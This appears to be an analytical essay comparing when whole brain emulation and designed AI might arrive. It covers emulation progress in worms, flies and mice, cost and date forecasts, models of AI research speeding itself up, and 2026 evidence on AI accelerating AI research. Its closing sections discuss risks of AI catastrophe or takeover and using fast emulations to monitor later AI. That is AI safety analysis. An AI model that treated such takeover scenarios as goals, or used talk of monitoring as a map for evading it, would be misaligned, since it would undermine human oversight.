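Schons thinks any viable emulation must include a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and chemical signals such as hormones, accurate activity in the neurons, and rules for how connections change with experience. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, the most advanced model of the worm crawls in a realistic zigzag and responds to simple sensory signals, but it can't learn. Part of the difficulty is that the wiring doesn't determine what the neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated worm neurons with light and measured how signals spread between more than 23,000 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals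 that act outside the synapses. Even the best recordings of a worm's natural activity cover only about half its neurons when it is held still, and less than a third when it can move.

Fruit flies have more neurons, about 140,000 in the brain, but simulations of them have got further. In 2024 a group at Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals into a model of the whole fly brain, and the resulting activity matched recordings from feeding flies reasonably well. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the model needed little tuning. Every neuron had the same settings, and each connection's strength was its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. They had also silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere.

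In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, connected a model of this kind to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae but can't form a memory, because the model has no rules for changing its connections. That September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's central nervous system. The map includes the brain and the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body, so modellers can now trace a route from a fly's brain towards its legs.

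Within days, people were posting videos of "fly brains" playing video games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose source he could find, and most of them didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. One creator said his fly had trained heavily on a single music track, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, most of the performance came from a flexible program trained on top of the wiring.

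Lifelike movement is weak evidence of a good emulation. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes joining a worm's neural wiring to the simulated body of a fly, with a trained neural network translating the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. A trained interface can thus produce the right behaviour from the wrong brain, so emulation researchers also need to test the model's internal workings, for example by checking whether disabling a cell has the same effect in the model as in the animal.

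The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a mouse or human brain would therefore have to infer how each cell behaves from its shape and chemistry, using rules learned in smaller animals.

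### Dates and costs for a human emulation

Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm map and costs about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mouse neurons are larger, and checking the tracing alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require the full cost to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human. Software is lowering the cost quickly. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, cuts human checking about 80-fold.

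Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could be ten times higher, and the mouse emulation could take ten years longer. The human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay it to the end of the century.

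The emulation Schons forecasts is also less useful than an em. Researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains, so he expects the first human emulation to be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality. A company that wants a thousand copies of its best programmer needs that programmer's skills, but a generic emulation might have to learn to program, and perhaps to talk, before it could do the work.

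Twelve years ago, these dates would have put emulation well ahead of designed AI. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) drew 100,000 random scenarios for how much computing an emulation needs, how fast computers improve, and when scanning and neuroscience are ready. Emulation arrived once the computing, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. The median date was 2064, half of the scenarios fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4 percent came before 2040. These figures leave out scenarios where emulation never arrives. Sandberg warned that the results mostly restated his own guesses.

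In 2014, a date of 2064 for brain emulation was centuries earlier than the date for designed AI implied by Hanson's survey of AI researchers, but it now looks late compared with most forecasts of designed AI. The obstacles to emulation have also changed. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of Sandberg's scenarios, which allowed projects to spend up to $1 billion on it. A project with that budget could probably already rent enough computing power, since one emulation would cost about $350 million a year to run on today's chips, but it would still lack the brain scan and the rules for simulating it, which nobody has yet.

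### How close designed AI is

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes what this prediction would involve and gives reasons for scepticism. The period Anthropic named has now begun. AI is doing research-level work in some fields, but according to 80,000 Hours it still falls short on messy, real-world jobs, such as managing the staff, suppliers and paperwork of a café.

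Forecasters who track AI's progress in programming have shortened their estimates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland cut their estimates of how long AI's "time horizon" takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete. With Kokotajlo's spring 2026 settings, the AI Futures Project model gave June 2028 for an AI that can take over a leading company's coding. Changing two of those settings to Lifland's moved the date to December 2029. Full human-level ability would come somewhat later, but still well before Schons's late 2040s.

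Sandberg's old distribution roughly shows how much the conclusion depends on these dates. Suppose designed AI has the same chance of arriving in every year from 2027, set so the median falls on a chosen date, and the arrival dates of designed AI and emulation are independent.

| Median date for human-level AI | Chance that emulation comes first |
| --- | --- |
| 2030 (Patel's expectation) | under 1 percent |
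| 2040 (Erdil's median for full automation) | about 17 percent |
| 2047 (Korzekwa's survey of AI researchers) | about 29 percent |

These percentages overstate the chance of an emulation era, because they are conditional on emulation being feasible and include cases where only a single expensive emulation comes first, which wouldn't amount to an era. Even so, the possibility is nearly negligible for people who expect human-level AI within a few years, though not for those who accept the survey date.

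### From human-level AI to the first emulation

If designed AI arrives first, it could help develop brain emulation. Tracing neurons, planning experiments and writing the simulation would all become much faster. But some of the work has to be done on physical brain tissue, and most of the steps have to be done in order, which would limit the speedup.

The least understood part is how synapses and cells change over hours and days. One way to learn the rules is to grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them, and read out their chemistry. The neurons need one to three months to mature, and each reading destroys the cells, so it captures only one moment. A million measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed. Molecular simulations could replace some of these experiments, but current methods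 cost far more per measurement.

The next step is a trial on a whole mouse brain, probably several. Scanning destroys the brain, so if the builders discover afterwards that they failed to stain for an important protein, they can't go back and stain the same brain for it. Even with a two-month cycle of building, testing and correcting, these trials add several months.

Technicians would then cut a human brain into about 1.2 million one-cubic-millimetre blocks, set each block in a gel, swell the gel so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses, and stain it. The chemistry takes several weeks however many people work on it. Imaging would take about 16,000 microscope-years with equipment somewhat better than today's.

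| Step | Shortest plausible time |
| --- | --- |
| Growing neurons for experiments | 1 to 3 months per batch |
| Trial scans of mice | several months |
| Chemical preparation of the human brain | several weeks |
| Imaging the human brain | 12 months with 16,000 microscopes, 3 months with 64,000 |

If everything works the first time and money is unlimited, the total is about six months. Over a year is more realistic, partly because testing takes time. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal for an hour but drift over weeks, as a person's mood and memory can during a long course of drugs, so testers would have to run it for weeks to notice.

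Even a very capable AI would probably have to slice a brain to scan it, because scanning a living brain in enough detail seems physically infeasible. Mapping the synapses requires a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres. Functional MRI resolves about a tenth of a millimetre, which is several thousand times coarser, and the sharper optical methods work only to a depth of about a millimetre.

Schons is less optimistic about help from AI. He expects it to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, each of which can fail. He was writing about the ordinary course of AI progress, without a sudden investment of tens of billions of dollars, but his reasons also apply to a rushed project and make a delay of several years plausible.

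Even the shortest delay is long by the standards of Hanson's scenario. If human-level AI made the economy double every month, as Hanson expects emulations to do, the economy would double six to twelve times before the first emulation was running. That is about as much growth as he expects in the whole emulation era.

### A halt on designed AI

An era could still happen if governments stopped the development of designed AI and kept it stopped while somebody built emulations. Suppose AI is already good enough to help, so that the project takes *T* = 12 months, and the halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. The chance that it lasts long enough is

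*P* = e^(−*hT*).

Finishing Δ months sooner raises this by about *h*Δe^(−*hT*). The gain is small if the halt is very stable, because the project would have finished anyway, or if the halt is very fragile, because it would collapse long before the project finished. The gain is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(e*T*).

An extra $100 million for emulation research before human-level AI might save only about 0.3 months, because AI could soon redo most of what researchers had learned by then and the slowest steps would still remain. With Δ = 0.3, the largest possible gain is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9 percentage points.

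| Monthly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 12 months | Gain from finishing 0.3 months sooner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 89% | 0.3 points |
| 8.3% (1/12) | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 25% | 5% | 0.4 points |

Larger changes matter much more. The result depends only on the product *hT*, so halving either the build time or the monthly chance of collapse would raise the middle row from 37 to 61 percent. Nobody knows in advance how to cut six months from the build time, so a government that wanted emulations would do better to try to make the halt last.

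The 12 months also depend on the halt coming late. If governments stop AI before it can do most of the scientific work, the project will take twenty years or more, on Schons's timetable. A halt has at least an even chance of lasting twenty years only if its chance of collapsing in any year is no more than about 3.4 percent.

Stopping the development of new AI wouldn't be enough to start an emulation era either. The AI that helped build the emulations would still exist, and would do most jobs far more cheaply than emulations could. Emulations would do most of the world's paid work only if the rules also kept existing AI out of those jobs, or if the halt lasted until emulations became cheap. If an era did start this way, its length would depend on politics. If the halt had a constant 1/12 chance of collapsing each month, the era would last another year on average, however long the halt had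 already held.

### Partial brain models

Emulation research might also bring designed AI forward. Researchers must build parts of an emulation before they can build a whole one, such as an accurate model of how a neuron changes over days, or of how a patch of cortex learns. AI developers could use these parts long before anyone had completed an emulation of a person. They could take a model of mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it on whatever tasks they liked. If it lacked some human mechanism, they could fill the gap with ordinary machine learning, which would make it more capable and less human. On this argument, even a project that got 95 percent of the way would do harm, because it would speed up designed AI without producing an emulation, and most projects that make any progress will stop before they finish.

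Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees about projects that aim at a complete human emulation but makes an exception for brain mapping. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm and thousands of small studies have already examined its local circuits in detail, so a map of the whole brain would tell AI developers little they couldn't already find. The map would be more useful for studying the older regions that produce innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. Those regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. He estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten a year, and at that rate studying them all would take centuries. He hopes knowing how these drives work would help people build AI with decent motives.

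Byrnes's critics reply that a published map makes it easier for somebody else to build a working model of the cortex, whatever the map's makers intended. He answers that simulating a brain without understanding it is hopelessly inefficient, like running an old video game by simulating every transistor in the console. The two sides also disagree about how much a small risk of hastening AI should count against research that might make it safer.

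Spending $100 million on the relevant kind of neuroscience would probably speed up AI's arrival only slightly while AI companies are moving fast. Modern AI draws little on recent neuroscience. If neuroscience accounts for 3 percent of AI progress, and $100 million is 7 percent of the world's annual spending on the relevant kind, the money would add about 0.2 percent of a year's progress, or 18 hours. A surprise discovery about how the brain learns could make the effect much larger.

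The same leaks would be more serious during a halt. New ideas from brain models would help people outside the agreement make progress, which would make the agreement more likely to collapse. If the leaks raised the monthly chance of collapse from 8.3 to 10 percent, the agreement's chance of lasting a year would fall from 37 to 30 percent. That drop is about seven times what the project could gain by finishing 0.3 months sooner.

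### Hanson's bet on the order

Hanson still leaned slightly toward emulations arriving first when GPT-3 was news. This follows from his estimates of up to a century for emulation and, as he told Bergal (2019), a century or more for human-level AI. Someone who accepts his estimate for emulation but expects designed AI in the 2030s would conclude that designed AI arrives first.

Hanson has also bet money on the main assumption of his book. His bet with Joshua Fox concerns the first moment when human-level machines routinely control more computing power than biological humans do, counting brains as computers. Hanson wins if emulations, or AI closely derived from them, control more of that power than other AI does.

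A rough calculation suggests that moment could come in about six years if the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold a year. By the estimates in the previous section, one H100 chip does about as many operations per second as a human brain, and the world has the equivalent of about 40 million H100s. With eight billion people, all human brains together do about 200 times as many operations per second as all those chips. The bet counts operations differently, so the date could be well off, but if the AI running on the chips is at human level by then, Fox would win the bet in the early 2030s.

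## How much faster AI research goes with more and faster researchers

If emulations arrived first, the length of their era would depend mainly on how much they sped up research on designed AI. Forecasts of hours or weeks assume that progress rises almost in proportion to the amount of thinking researchers do, while forecasts of a year or more assume that it rises much less. Emulations could add thinking by copying researchers and by running them faster. But AI research also needs experiments, which take computing power and calendar time, and emulations don't automatically bring more of either.

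### More researchers

Doubling the number of researchers in a field usually less than doubles its progress. People working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and once they have found the easy ideas, the rest take more effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains in AI that can't be repeated: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

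Economists measure the effect of adding researchers by comparing how fast a technology improves with how fast its research workforce grows. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over that period, density doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. For the American economy as a whole, each doubling of effort went with only about a third of a doubling of productivity. The two figures differ by a factor of about fifteen, so neither is a safe guide to AI.

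On Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives another reason to expect little from extra researchers. Formal researchers are a tiny fraction of the workforce, so if innovation rose in proportion to their number, countries could grow much faster by employing more of them. But he sees little relation between countries' growth and their research spending. This is weak evidence about a single field, though, because countries also use each other's discoveries.

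### When better software supplies the researchers

AI research is unusual because its product can do more of the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models a world in which AI has fully automated AI research while the supply of computing power stays fixed. Better software then provides more research labour, which produces better software. The outcome depends on how much automation initially speeds up research, how far software can improve, and the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

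The threshold is *r* = 1. Suppose software has just doubled, so the same computers now do research twice as fast. Ideas have also become harder to find, so the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one. It therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long, which is less than the last doubling took if *r* is above 1 and more if it is below. The exponent *a* in the simple version of Shulman's model is the same quantity.

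Tadepalli's central estimate for AI software is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The interval covers very different futures, even if parallel researchers never duplicate each other's work:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 2.3 times as long | 300 years |
| 1.07 | 4 percent shorter | 8 months |
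| 2.52 | 34 percent shorter | 3 months |

In his simulations, progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of cases. Most of the uncertainty that better data could remove is about how fast AI software has been getting more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, 85 percent end in an explosion, compared with none of the slowest fifth. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the evidence for returns above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain, and argues that targeted experiments would do more to settle the question than further modelling of weak data.

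Tadepalli also adds a second requirement, about quality. Standard growth models treat enough mediocre researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his model, the tasks that only humans can do hold back all the others. If AI can do a share *α* of research tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour raises output by at most a factor of

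(1 − *α*)^(−2.56).

That is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90 percent. He estimates that AI's range of tasks is probably growing fast enough to meet this requirement, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle.

Emulations would meet the quality requirement from the start, because they could do every task a human researcher does, and a laboratory could copy a researcher like Radford instead of hiring students. But the feedback loop works less well for them, because progress in designed AI doesn't make emulations cheaper to run. Emulated researchers could create that loop by working on their own efficiency, as Shulman imagined, but the estimates of *r* come from AI models, which engineers can redesign much more freely than emulations.

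AI research would also speed itself up if early versions of designed AI helped with it, as AI already does in 2026. Without either kind of feedback, emulations would give AI research a large one-time boost, and progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find, unless the supply of emulations or computers kept growing.

### Faster researchers

Speeding researchers up is better than adding the same amount of labour through hiring, because a single fast mind can build each step on the last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold gain in labour to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. She doubts that a company could match that gain no matter how many people it hired.

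By Hanson's square-root law, a thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress 32-fold. Running the original researchers a thousand times faster could speed up purely mental work a thousandfold.

Experiments don't speed up with the researchers, however. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation that starts a 30-day training run waits about 82 subjective years for the result. Suppose a project today alternates 30 days of thinking with 30 days of training. With emulations at that speed, the thinking takes 43 minutes and the training still takes 30 days, so the project goes only twice as fast. In general, if waiting takes up a share *w* of a project's time and researchers run *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

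1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

| Share of time now spent waiting | Gain at 5 times human speed | Gain at 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 3.6 times | 9.9 times |
| 1% | 4.8 times | 91 times |

At five times human speed, about the most that current chips would allow, the 30-day run would feel like five months to the researcher. That wait is tolerable, and the researcher can work on something else in the meantime. When waiting takes up half of the time, running the researchers another 200 times faster speeds up the research very little.

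Emulations would presumably change how they worked. They could break a long experiment into several short ones, get more out of old results, or spread a training run over more chips to finish it sooner. The last option needs more computing power, and the others help only to the extent that careful thought can replace experiments.

### Computing power as a limit

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing and researchers can replace each other in AI research. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If AI companies can easily use computing in place of researchers, they should have responded by buying a lot more computing per employee. The "elasticity of substitution", *σ*, is the percentage by which computing per researcher rises when researchers become 1 percent more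 expensive relative to computing. If *σ* is above 1, more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either eventually limits progress, however much there is of the other.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Their simplest analysis gave *σ* = 2.58, so researchers and computing looked like good substitutes. But the largest models had also grown enormously, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, *σ* came out at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

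The difference matters a great deal for emulations. If thinking and computing start out equally important, and only the amount of thinking increases, total research effort rises as follows:

| Increase in thinking | *σ* = 2.58 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | no gain |
| 1,000 times | 330 times | 32 times | 2 times | no gain |
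| 1 million times | 320,000 times | 1,000 times | 2 times | no gain |

Whitfill and Wu point out that if *σ* is below 1, software progress can accelerate without limit only if each advance makes the next proportional advance easier. A fixed number of human researchers could then also have produced such acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The near-zero estimate deserves less weight than the other one because the data behind it are worse. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research. Based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data contain no real variation in the quantity the second analysis studies. They warn that this estimate could be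 badly wrong if the ratio changed.

Researchers can also get around the limit by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, a company can run a thousand small tests with the computing needed for one full-scale test. A fixed saving only raises the number of useful experiments at the start. But if emulations kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests, the same computers would support more and more of them. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so his 49 percent is too high if experiments are the main constraint.

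### What AI researchers have shown in 2026

AI models are the best available evidence about emulated researchers, because companies can copy them and run them faster than people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, using eight new problems in AI development, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested decided what to try, and a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and reported back. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 chip. The paper compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem, from a group of 24 experts who had the same coding AI and budget.

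Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best experts, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Because each attempt ran one experiment at a time on one chip, it reached the same score in less than half the chip time. GPT-4, released in 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. So good judgment can replace some computing, and AI's judgment is improving quickly.

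The quality of the models' final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality. None contained a structural component missing from the existing literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, to imitate the vaguer goals of real research, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

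One of their tests resembles the situation of an emulation with decades to think during a training run. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of two novels, or until the current experiment had finished. It began predicting results and deciding in advance when it would abandon an experiment. Its computing efficiency rose 1.38-fold, for 53 percent more money, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. The test also allowed far less thinking than an emulation could do in 82 years.

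METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence about a whole company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on a combined benchmark scale at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

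In August, Anthropic publicly estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

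Cotra worked backwards from METR's result to estimate the gain in labour behind it. Progress in AI comes partly from larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace requires software to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Software progress needs both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally (*σ* = 1 in the table), labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Sustaining the faster pace as ideas get harder to find raises the figure to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain at about 12 times. So making researchers about ten times as productive has roughly doubled the speed of progress.

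The same reasoning gives a rough figure for much faster researchers. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, more spending 2.5 and better algorithms 3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45 percent of this growth. If labour became a thousand times as productive, algorithms would improve 32 times as fast, and overall progress would speed up about 15-fold at first, assuming hardware kept improving at its old pace.

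Nobody knows how long such a speedup would last. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Genewein and colleagues think accelerating growth usually slows long before it approaches infinity, and say it is unknown at what point this would happen in AI research.

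### What carries over to emulations

Emulated researchers would face the same limits on parallel work as AI models, their experiments would take just as long, and they would gain just as much from choosing those experiments well. But the rapid improvement that Jaffe and Sherburn measured in AI models wouldn't apply to them. AI models got better because each new one replaced its predecessor, whereas a copied researcher starts with the original's judgment and gains only what a person gains from experience. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the chance that improving judgment alone would cause an explosion rose from 51 to 88 percent. Emulations could improve that quickly only if their owners found ways to alter them.

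Emulations would also be much more expensive. An attempt at a TasteVal problem cost $282 on average with Claude Opus 5.5 and about $9,100 with a human expert. Emulating that expert on today's chips would cost about $40,000 for the first hour.

Emulations would bring abilities that the AI tests barely cover. Researchers in TasteVal work on a problem they are given, while a laboratory's best people also decide which problems are worth solving. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon. An emulation of one of those researchers could do that work immediately. This advantage may be short-lived. Emulations that arrived today would also join laboratories where AI had already multiplied the staff's output, so a thousandfold gain over unaided researchers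 would be only about a hundredfold gain over Anthropic's current staff, unless the emulations could use AI tools equally well at their own speed.

### Values that give days, months or years

How long emulated researchers would need depends on how much research effort rises, how much work is left, and whether effort keeps growing afterwards. Suppose research effort currently doubles every year. Each further year of progress at today's pace then takes as much research as everything done before it. At the current level of effort, one year of progress would take about 1.4 years of work, and five years would take about 45. This is a harsher assumption than the one in Hanson's remaining-distance formula, which treats each year of progress as equally hard.

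If emulations suddenly multiplied researchers' thinking by 1,000, research effort would rise 330-fold, 32-fold or twofold, depending on how well thinking substitutes for computing. In the last two columns, computers and emulations both double every month after that jump, as in Hanson's economy.

| Rise in research effort | 1 year of progress left, effort then constant | 5 years left, effort then constant | 5 years left, effort doubles monthly | 21 years left, effort doubles monthly |
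| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 330 times (*σ* = 2.58) | 1.6 days | 7 weeks | 5 weeks | 16 months |
| 32 times (*σ* = 1) | 17 days | 17 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| 2 times (*σ* = 0.5) | 9 months | 22 years | 8 months | 2 years |

The era can last just days only if designed AI is almost finished when emulations arrive and thinking is a good substitute for experiments. If five years of progress remain, the era lasts weeks or months in most cases, and more than a year only if computing stops growing and extra thinking can't make up for it. If designed AI is as far away as the survey date of 2047, the era lasts between 16 months and two years, even though the initial boost varies by a factor of 165, because almost all of the work is done after the economy has grown. Hanson's "year or two" is therefore reasonable for someone who accepts both that date and an economy that doubles monthly.

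If designed AI joined the research before it was finished, all of these times would be shorter, and much shorter if *r* is well above 1. The computing power that emulations need would lengthen them. All the AI chips in the world today would run about 2,000 emulations, which at five times human speed would do the work of 10,000 people. If AI research already employs 100,000 people, a thousandfold increase in thinking would take about 10,000 times as many chips, or more than 13 doublings of the supply.

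## What a short or long era means for the safety of the later transition

If emulated researchers could finish designed AI in a few weeks, they would have only a few weeks to make it safe. A longer era would leave more time for safety work, but the emulations' own society could also go wrong in that time.

### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humanity would face one dangerous transition if designed AI came first, but two if emulations did: the arrival of emulations, and later the arrival of designed AI in a world that emulations run. 80,000 Hours gives this as one reason to doubt that speeding up emulation research would be good overall.

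Let *r*₁ be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Let *r*₂ be the chance that designed AI then causes one, and *r*₀ the chance that it does so if it comes first. Emulations first is the safer order only if

(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) > 1 − *r*₀.

If *r*₀ is 30 percent and emulations would halve the danger from designed AI to 15 percent, *r*₁ has to be below about 18 percent.

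Bostrom did expect *r*₂ to be lower than *r*₀. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of his chapter 14, lists his reasons. Emulations would already be fast and numerous when designed AI arrived, so it wouldn't outpace them as suddenly as it would biological humans. They would also be closer to it in ability, and a smaller gap probably makes control easier. If they were smarter than humans, they might handle the problem better. The group that built the first emulations could also use them to extend its lead, and then develop designed AI without pressure from rivals to hurry.

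Most of these advantages take time to appear. A day after the first emulation starts running, there may be only a handful, no smarter than the people they came from. The exception is the longer lead, which could benefit a secretive project even if emulations never did much of the world's work.

In chapter 11, Bostrom argues that even if the first transition leaves power spread among many competitors, the second might let one of them take control of everything. A long and peaceful balance of power among emulations therefore wouldn't guarantee a peaceful end to their era.

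He concluded that emulations would probably make the arrival of designed AI safer, but that it was very unclear whether two transitions would carry more total risk than one. He thought promoting emulation makes more sense for people who are pessimistic about biological humans' ability to control AI, and less sense for those who worry a lot about brain-inspired AI or about a world with many competing powers.

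### Four thousand years of thought

Anna Salamon makes a more optimistic case in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011). She cites an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulations would make the arrival of human-level AI safer. Workshop attendees are hardly a neutral sample, but she also describes three ways emulations could have this effect.

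One way emulations could make the later transition safer relies on existing knowledge of human psychology. Before anyone builds an emulation, planners could choose suitable people to copy and design institutions that give the copies good incentives. This doesn't require a long era, since most of the work comes before it. Bostrom pointed out that we have much less idea how modified emulations would behave, so this approach may become less useful as the era goes on and more emulations are modified.

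The second mechanism is monitoring. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would make it easier to watch later, less humanlike AI. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would experience almost six weeks in which to study what an AI did in one hour. But the advantage shrinks if the AI also runs fast or in many copies, and extra time helps only if the emulation can understand what it sees. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has helped set up several AI safety organisations, doubted that emulation would let people keep up with AI and said that little could have helped horses stay competitive with cars.

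Salamon's third mechanism is a shift in the balance between thinking and computing power. Faster computers let people build AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. Emulations would speed up along with their computers, so from their point of view the computers would hardly improve. Each researcher would have far more thinking time for every unit of computing, and would therefore have a reason to look for deep theoretical understanding. This is plausible if the number of computers grows slowly. In Hanson's economy, however, the stock of hardware might double every month, so emulations that wanted to use brute force could wait for more machines.

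In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon imagined an arms race like the one for the atomic bomb, in which she estimated that the US had a four-year lead. If the leader in a similar race for emulations could run them at 1,000 times human speed, a four-year lead would give them four thousand subjective years to design careful safety measures.

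The multiplication is correct, but the leader would have to hold off designed AI for four calendar years, about twice as long as Hanson expects the whole era to last. Hanson thought the winner of a race to emulation would be at most about a year ahead. A one-year lead would give 1,000 years of thought at a thousandfold speedup, or five years at the highest speed that present chips would probably allow.

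The leader also has to keep its emulations secret, since a rival that steals a copy can run it just as fast. Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) tentatively recommends openness instead, arguing that open research and free software would make emulation safer if people can keep the computers secure. But openness would give up the lead that Salamon's four thousand years depend on, so a government would have to choose between the added safety and the lead.

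### What fits into a year

Some safety work is mostly thinking, such as looking for flaws in an argument that a system is safe, working out what goals to give it, or proving that a program meets its specification. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would get through a forty-year career of such work in about two weeks.

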